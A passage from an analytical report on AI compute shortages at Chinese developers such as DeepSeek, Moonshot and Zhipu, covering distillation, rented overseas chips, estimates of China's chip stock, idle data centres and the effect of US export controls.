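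Distillation can replace only a small part of pre-training. Constantin reports that Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. If each exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, they would total 115 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used to pre-train V4 Pro. The exchanges would be useful mostly for post-training, which is probably where the safeguards slowed Zhipu.

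How much Moonshot relied on distillation is disputed. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). In November a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards had slowed its work and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

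Distillation extends well beyond Moonshot. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), also a Reuters report, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and describes distillation as a way to offset the chip controls.

The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports an internal estimate by DeepSeek's researchers that the company's lag behind the best American models could grow from between three and six months to nine months. The estimate assumes a complete end to distillation, not a loss of chips. The headline of Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) mentions the nine months alongside export controls, chips and distillation, which makes it easy to attribute the whole lag to chips.

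### Moonshot's rented chips

Moonshot is more exposed to the rental rule than Zhipu because it rents compute abroad for training. Zhipu has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, according to Constantin. But the insider's forecast for GLM-5.5 implies that Zhipu was using foreign compute for that model or had planned to.

Accounts of how Moonshot trained K3 differ in detail:

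- Radio Seoul's *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, says that Alibaba, a major investor in Moonshot, provided about 20,000 Nvidia chips.
- Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* reports that Moonshot combined capacity from several cloud providers.
- Cornelißen, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial.

All three could be true, because Alibaba also uses chips abroad. The New York Times reported that another company ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, though this does not show that K3 was trained there.

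If the Bloomberg figure is right, Moonshot had access to nearly ten times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, but it still stopped selling new subscriptions three days after releasing K3. The pause was not a sign that Moonshot could not train a large model. The company had still felt constrained, however. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) quotes its president, Yutong Zhang, saying at Davos that "we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute".

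By autumn Moonshot was looking for more computing power. It wanted to rent at least 8,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Europe, according to *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa* (Dobler, 2026). It mainly wanted them for inference but also asked about training clusters, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The search is therefore better evidence of a general shortage than of a stalled training run.

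Moonshot then lost a contract. The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that it abandoned a deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia in the week that Washington announced the rental rule. In late October, renting one B300, a Blackwell chip, cost $7.72 an hour, according to an index cited by The Business Times. At that price:

chips rented for a year = $150 million ÷ ($7.72 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 2,200

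Long contracts usually cost less per hour, so the deal may have covered more chips. The deal's cancellation is the strongest evidence that the rule deprived a Chinese developer of compute, because it is an event rather than a prediction. But Moonshot could not have used those chips for any model it had already released, and it is unclear how many of them it planned to use for training.

Moonshot may also have rented a small amount of restricted hardware in China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg saw documents for a rental of 32 servers, which Moonshot disputes. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips, too few to replace the Indonesian deal.

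### DeepSeek's missing R2

The best-known delay is to R2, the expected successor to DeepSeek's R1, though DeepSeek never announced a date for it. In February 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people, that the company had planned to launch R2 in early May and now wanted to release it sooner. On 28 May DeepSeek released only an update to R1.

In June The Information reported that Liang Wenfeng was dissatisfied with R2's performance and that DeepSeek had not set a release date. It also warned that a shortage of Nvidia chips could limit R2's adoption, because most cloud customers running R1 used the H20, which the US had restricted in April. That warning was about serving R2 once it was finished, so it doesn't support the claim that a lack of H20s stopped DeepSeek from training it.

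In August the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had been unable to complete a successful training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, which Chinese authorities had encouraged it to use after R1's success. Technical problems persisted even with Huawei engineers in DeepSeek's office, so the company went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference. One person with knowledge of the matter said the training problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed its May launch date. The newspaper also mentioned slow data labelling.

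If that account is right, DeepSeek lost time because it tried to train on unsuitable chips under political pressure, and it still had Nvidia chips to return to. The delay would then be evidence that Ascends were a poor substitute for Nvidia chips in training in 2025, but it couldn't be used to estimate how many Nvidia chips DeepSeek lacked.

The lack of a model named R2 also makes the delay look worse than it was. In August 2025 DeepSeek released V3.1, which combined step-by-step reasoning and ordinary answers in one model, so the company no longer needed a separate R series. V3.2 followed in December. Customers kept getting better models, although both were updates of V3.

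### Sixteen months between V3 and V4

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and a preview of V4, its next newly pre-trained flagship, in April 2026. According to Tech Jack Solutions, observers had expected V4 at the Lunar New Year, in late February and in early March 2026, but it did not appear. DeepSeek had given no release date, so it did not miss a deadline. The site's explanation, that training on Ascend chips had proved difficult, comes from commentators in the AI community and is weak evidence.

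DeepSeek's published figures offer a better way to test whether compute could explain the wait. V4 Pro needed about 2.9 times as much pre-training compute as V3, and the smaller V4 Flash needed about 0.76 times as much. If DeepSeek had still had only V3's cluster of 2,048 H800s and the same efficiency, the runs would have taken:

V4 Pro: 2.788 million chip-hours × 2.9 ÷ 2,048 ÷ 24 ≈ 165 days

V4 Flash: 2.788 million chip-hours × 0.76 ÷ 2,048 ÷ 24 ≈ 43 days

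Together that is about seven months, not counting experiments. DeepSeek probably had more chips than this by early 2026, but according to the leaked investor transcript, most of its chips arrived only in the month or two before 20 May, too late for V4. A shortage could therefore account for several of the 16 months. The new design, the data labelling and the failed attempt on Ascend chips could account for much of the rest.

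Training on domestic chips had become more practical by then. Fortune reports that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, launched LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 and said it had trained the model entirely on Chinese-made chips. This shows that at least one company could complete such a run, but not how long it took or whether Nvidia chips would have produced a better model.

### Delays that more chips would not prevent

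Some delays are deliberate. Zhipu postponed releasing GLM-5.3's weights openly for safety reasons, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed it was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given such a reason. An outsider who looked only at the weights' release date could have attributed the delay to slow training.

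Building new software also takes time. TMTPost (2026) reports that Moonshot rebuilt its reinforcement learning system before releasing K2.5. Marketing can also change a release date. Moonshot presented K3 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and a company might hold back a finished model for such an event or rush an unfinished one.

Failed runs are harder to classify, because the fault may lie in the software while a chip shortage lengthens the delay. If a 60-day run fails halfway and engineers have to start again, they lose 30 days. With twice as many chips and perfect scaling, they would have lost 15.

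### Did Moonshot slow down after K3?

Moonshot's releases up to October 2026 show no slowdown:

| Release | Date | Days since the release above |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 200 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 170 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October 2026 | 100 |

K3.1 Pro was probably an update rather than a newly pre-trained model. A headline from 财新网 describes it as a new iteration of Kimi's 3-trillion-parameter model, a size close to K3's 2.8 trillion. It is therefore fairer to compare the last interval with the one between K2 and K2 Thinking, an update that Moonshot released in November 2025, according to The Star's *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026). That interval was about four months, so Moonshot updated K3 slightly faster even though it had stopped new subscriptions 97 days earlier.

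This is good evidence that rationing did not halt Moonshot's post-training, but weaker evidence about pre-training, which takes much longer and is not publicly visible until a new model appears. Development may have slowed elsewhere. In July, Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* reported that Chinese companies were speeding up their releases, but by mid-November 财新网 described slower updates and a shift towards office tools and other applications.

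K4's release date can test whether the rental rule delayed the model only if analysts choose the right baseline. Moonshot's six-month interval between major releases counts K2.5 as one. K3 came 370 days after K2, so a K4 released in mid-2027 would follow K3 after about the same interval. To show that the rule had delayed K4, an analyst would need evidence that Moonshot had planned to release it around January 2027, or that the company had cut back or postponed a training run when it lost its overseas chips.

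## Do the signals agree with outside estimates of China's chips?

The signals are compatible with outside estimates, but neither can confirm the other. One detailed estimate puts the computing power available to Chinese companies at the equivalent of 1.8 million to 4.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, a range far too wide to show whether a particular developer is short of compute. The signals are more useful for showing when shortages arose. Limits on users mostly followed jumps in demand, while warnings to investors followed cuts in supply. A shortage can coexist with the reported idle data centres in China because much of the idle capacity is of little use to the companies that need more.

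### What the estimates count

Researchers usually convert different chips into H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from about April 2026, uses this unit to add up four sources of chips:

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
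| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips used remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Aqib Zakaria, who made the estimate, counted legal imports mainly from sales data and Chinese-designed chips mainly from shipment figures. Chips abroad were much harder to count, so he gave each known data-centre project a range of possible sizes, allowed for undiscovered projects, and had a computer draw random values from these ranges many times. The smuggling figure is also sensitive to new evidence. News of a single American case raised the estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

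Nick Corvino's demand-side analysis in ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's models need for training and serving. It also arrived at about 2.8 million, and the two authors compared numbers only after finishing. Corvino warns that this method involves more guesswork and that both totals could be wrong. The method also can't show a shortage by itself, because the compute that models use doesn't include the requests that providers turned away.

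Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, or 660,000 H100 equivalents. That implies a total of about 2 million inside China, close to the 1.8 million in ChinaTalk's table when chips abroad are excluded. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States (*Geopolitics of AI*).

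These estimates agree partly because they share data, so they don't count as separate confirmations. Zakaria used Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia and Huawei, and both smuggling estimates draw on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025).

Estimates of Huawei's computing power depend on whether they count finished chips or dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. An older estimate, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), reports that Huawei obtained about 3 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a proxy company, and that these could provide as much computing power as about 1 million H100s. ChinaTalk counts 1.25 million finished Huawei chips, or about 700,000 H100e. A 910B needs one die and a 910C needs two, so those chips would use about 1.9 million dies.

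China's official total is harder to compare. 虎嗅网 reports it as 2.45 million petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) for June 2026 but doesn't state the precision of the arithmetic. The total would equal about 2.5 million H100s if it counts 16-bit operations, but only half as many if it counts 8-bit ones, because an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast.

Measuring chips in H100e also understates China's serving capacity. ChinaTalk counts nearly 1.5 million H20s as 224,000 H100e, although it considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for inference. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise the total from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million. China could therefore have much more serving capacity than the headline figure suggests, without having more training compute.

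### Why a national total says little about one developer

The leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng's investor meeting put DeepSeek's fleet at the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips. If that is right, DeepSeek had about 0.7% of ChinaTalk's estimated national total. ChinaTalk's range spans 3 million H100e, or 150 times DeepSeek's fleet. The total could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips without making DeepSeek's account any more or less likely.

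China has more than enough chips in total to train a model of DeepSeek's size. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's V3, pre-training V4 Pro would take about 8.1 million chip-hours:

8.1 million chip-hours ÷ 2.8 million chips ≈ 2.9 hours

Nobody could connect all those chips for a single run, and their owners use them for other work. The calculation shows that a developer's usable compute depends on how many suitable chips it can use together, and for how long.

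Ownership is very uneven. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that ByteDance alone occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data-centre capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a single Huawei-owned site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100e, four times DeepSeek's stated fleet.

One company's shortage is weak evidence of a national shortage, because its rivals may have taken the chips it wanted. Shortages at several companies at once are stronger evidence, especially if they use different suppliers and did not all release popular models that month.

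### Do shortages follow demand or supply?

The main episodes fall into two groups:

| Episode | Change in demand | Change in supply |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek stops API sales, 6 February 2025 | It had released R1 17 days earlier | The H20 was still legal to buy |
| Tencent's capex falls, mid-2025 | Cloud customers still wanted more | Washington had required H20 licences in April |
| Zhipu caps its coding plan, January 2026 | GLM-4.7 had brought a surge of users | Washington eased its policy on the H200 that month |
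| Moonshot pauses subscriptions, July 2026 | It had released K3 three days earlier | No comparable change that week |
| DeepSeek limits free chat, 15 November 2026 | Use on OpenRouter had nearly quadrupled in two months | Nvidia's halt and the rental rule came days later |
| Tencent and Alibaba warn investors, 18–19 November 2026 | Demand was still growing | Both restrictions arrived that week |

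Companies limited users after demand rose, even in a month when American policy was loosening. The clearest responses to supply came from Tencent and Alibaba, whose executives had to explain their spending and forecasts. None of the user limits in the table began in the eight months after Washington restricted the H20, when we would expect them if losing new chips had quickly reduced serving capacity. Stockpiles may have delayed the effect.

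But the timing of a shortage shows only what triggered it. Suppose a company runs at 95% of capacity because it cannot buy more chips. It can serve all its users until a new model increases demand by 20%, and then it has to ration access. The launch triggered the rationing, but the company was vulnerable because it had too few spare chips.

The number of chips in China was almost certainly rising during these episodes. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, nearly as much as ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese-designed chips combined up to then. But a shortage can worsen while the number of chips grows quickly if demand grows faster. If providers can meet all demand at first, and capacity then doubles while demand quadruples, they can serve only half of it.

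Legal imports could have increased the supply much further. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calculates that H200 sales at the American limit would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% from its projected 2026 level. But *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. That fits the reports that several internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

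An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so 40,000 of them would add less than 2% to ChinaTalk's total. The 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong would have added about 21%. On this evidence, Beijing's import limits substantially reduced supply in 2026.

### Idle data centres

The strongest sign against scarcity is that many Chinese data centres are partly idle. 虎嗅网 reports that China had more than 500 AI computing centres in operation by June 2026 and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, found that customers used 36.8% of the card-hours available in 2025, or 1.4 billion of 3.8 billion. A card-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. The research arm of Inspur, a server maker, put average use at about 30%.

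A much-repeated figure of 80% idle is less reliable. It comes from a JPMorgan report, and an analysis by the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), carried by 凤凰网, points out that it covers data centres of every kind, including those that host ordinary websites. Guancha also lists five things that people may mean by utilization:

- The share of cabinets that contain equipment.
- The share of installed machines that are switched on.
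- How busy the chips are when they run.
- How much of a training run is useful work, after losses to waiting and failures.
- How much of the capacity earns money.

Guancha cites a centre in western China, designed for about 1,000 chips, that had filled less than half of its cabinets and used less than 30% of the capacity of the servers in them. Someone could describe the centre as less than 50% full, less than 30% busy or, by multiplying the two, less than 15% used. The empty cabinets contain no chips, so they don't ease a company's chip shortage.

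The official card-hours give a rough idea of how many chips were idle:

available chips = 3.8 billion card-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 434,000

idle chips = 2.4 billion card-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 274,000

ChinaTalk's shipment figures total about 4.4 million legally imported and Chinese-designed chips. Even allowing for chips that arrived in 2025 or later, the official count seems to cover only a small part of the stock. It may leave out chips that the large internet companies use for themselves, which are probably used more heavily than the ones it counts.

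If the idle chips resembled Huawei's 910B, 274,000 of them would equal about 92,000 H100e. That is 3% of ChinaTalk's total but more than four times DeepSeek's stated fleet. The idle capacity would be valuable to a start-up if it were suitable and in one place.

### Why companies do not use the spare chips

Local governments built many of these centres without customers in mind. According to 虎嗅网, officials are judged on investment, the number of cabinets and theoretical computing power, while AI companies care about the cost of each useful card-hour. In 2024 there were 458 tenders for AI computing projects, and one county in Shandong planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble in which towns and counties have won projects from major cities, and notes concerns about overbuilding.

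Everlyn and colleagues explain that China's commercial data-centre industry originally built for many small customers, which left it with both high vacancy and too little capacity for AI. Old buildings may lack the power and cooling that dense racks of AI chips need.

Even when a centre has chips, a developer may not be able to use them. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) attributes the low use of weaker chips to incompatible software, poor scheduling and poor coordination between buyers and sellers. Guancha adds that a 1,000-chip cluster with slow links and crude scheduling may do less useful work than a well-tuned cluster of 200.

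Spare chips are hard to use for training when they are scattered in small groups. DeepSeek used 2,048 closely linked H800s to train V3. Twenty centres in different cities with 100 spare chips each would have almost as many, but the connections between them would be far too slow for the same kind of run. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* names this fragmentation, along with defects, as an obstacle to large training runs in China.

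Serving can use scattered chips more easily, but the timing also has to match. A centre whose chips are free only at 3 a.m. can't relieve DeepSeek's afternoon peak. Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, told a conference in November 2026 that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time", according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. Experts there described mismatches in chip model, time of day and region.

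Idle data centres are good evidence that China has enough of some kinds of AI hardware. They are much weaker evidence against a shortage of advanced chips, because local governments could have built too many centres even if those chips were scarce. Large idle clusters of recent Nvidia chips would be stronger evidence against a shortage, particularly if their rental prices were falling.

### Waste inside a busy cloud

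Even busy cloud providers waste capacity, because they offer many models, some of which customers seldom use. To answer quickly, a provider may keep each model loaded on its own chips. If a model receives one request every ten minutes and takes 30 seconds to answer, its chips work only 5% of the time, and no other model can use them the rest of the time.

Alibaba's engineers tried to reduce this waste with a system called Aegaeon, which Xiang and colleagues presented in 2025. Several models share a pool of GPUs, and a GPU can switch models between tokens instead of finishing a whole answer first. Switching fast enough that users don't notice is hard because the GPU has to load another model's parameters and keep track of unfinished conversations.

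In a trial on Alibaba's model marketplace, Aegaeon reportedly cut the number of GPUs needed for dozens of models from 1,192 to 213:

reduction = (1,192 − 213) ÷ 1,192 ≈ 82%

On those figures, each original chip did on average less than a fifth of the work that a pooled chip could do. A company can therefore gain a lot of serving capacity without buying a chip, which is another reason to discount Alibaba's later statement that none of its cards were idle. *Prism* (2025), which cites Aegaeon, takes another approach to the same problem by shifting chip memory between models.

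The saving would be much smaller across a whole company. If little-used models occupied a fifth of Alibaba's serving chips, cutting that share by 82% would free about 16% of the total. A popular model like DeepSeek's already keeps its chips busy at peak times, so pooling would not have prevented the November 2026 limits. Aegaeon also would not reduce the number of chips needed for a large training run, which uses all its chips continuously.

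### How tightly do the export controls bind?

Analysts draw different conclusions from this evidence. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the export controls should remain. The national totals support his view of the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google alone holds about 5 million H100e, nearly twice ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese companies. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026 and Huawei to produce 880,000.

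But export controls may not have caused all of the gap. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, told a US House committee in April 2026 that both the controls and a lack of capital limit Chinese developers, especially start-ups. Chan noted that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Without the controls, Chinese companies would probably still have bought fewer chips than their American rivals. Lack of capital is a weaker explanation for Tencent, which had cash to spare in 2025 and said it could not get the chips.

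Other observers believe better software and domestic chips have weakened the controls. In 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the controls, according to the headline of Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The executive had an interest in saying so, but Tencent's and Alibaba's growing use of domestic chips for inference supports a milder version of the claim.

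Memory is the main reason to doubt that China's domestic chip supply will keep growing fast enough to close the gap in training compute, although it could relieve queues in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year, about 430,000 depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in. Another 750,000 use slower memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

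A third argument is that China has more chips than official records show, so the shortage looks worse than it is. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips make up almost half of China's AI compute, and ChinaTalk's figures put the share at 52%. Nanos and colleagues' figure of 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China suggests an even larger hidden stock. That is enough power for roughly 1.1 million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including the rest of the server and cooling.

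Hidden chips would make a low estimate of China's total wrong, but they would not reduce the shortages observed at individual companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot presumably knew how many chips they had, including any they obtained quietly, when they limited their services. The possibility of hidden chips is a stronger objection to inferring a company's training compute from its legal purchases.

The chips abroad are probably more useful for training than ChinaTalk suggests. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large runs because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres, but that delay matters little when the developer only has to bring home the finished model. If the rental rule cut off all of this capacity, ChinaTalk's total would fall by about 36%, and Chinese developers would lose access to many of their most advanced chips.
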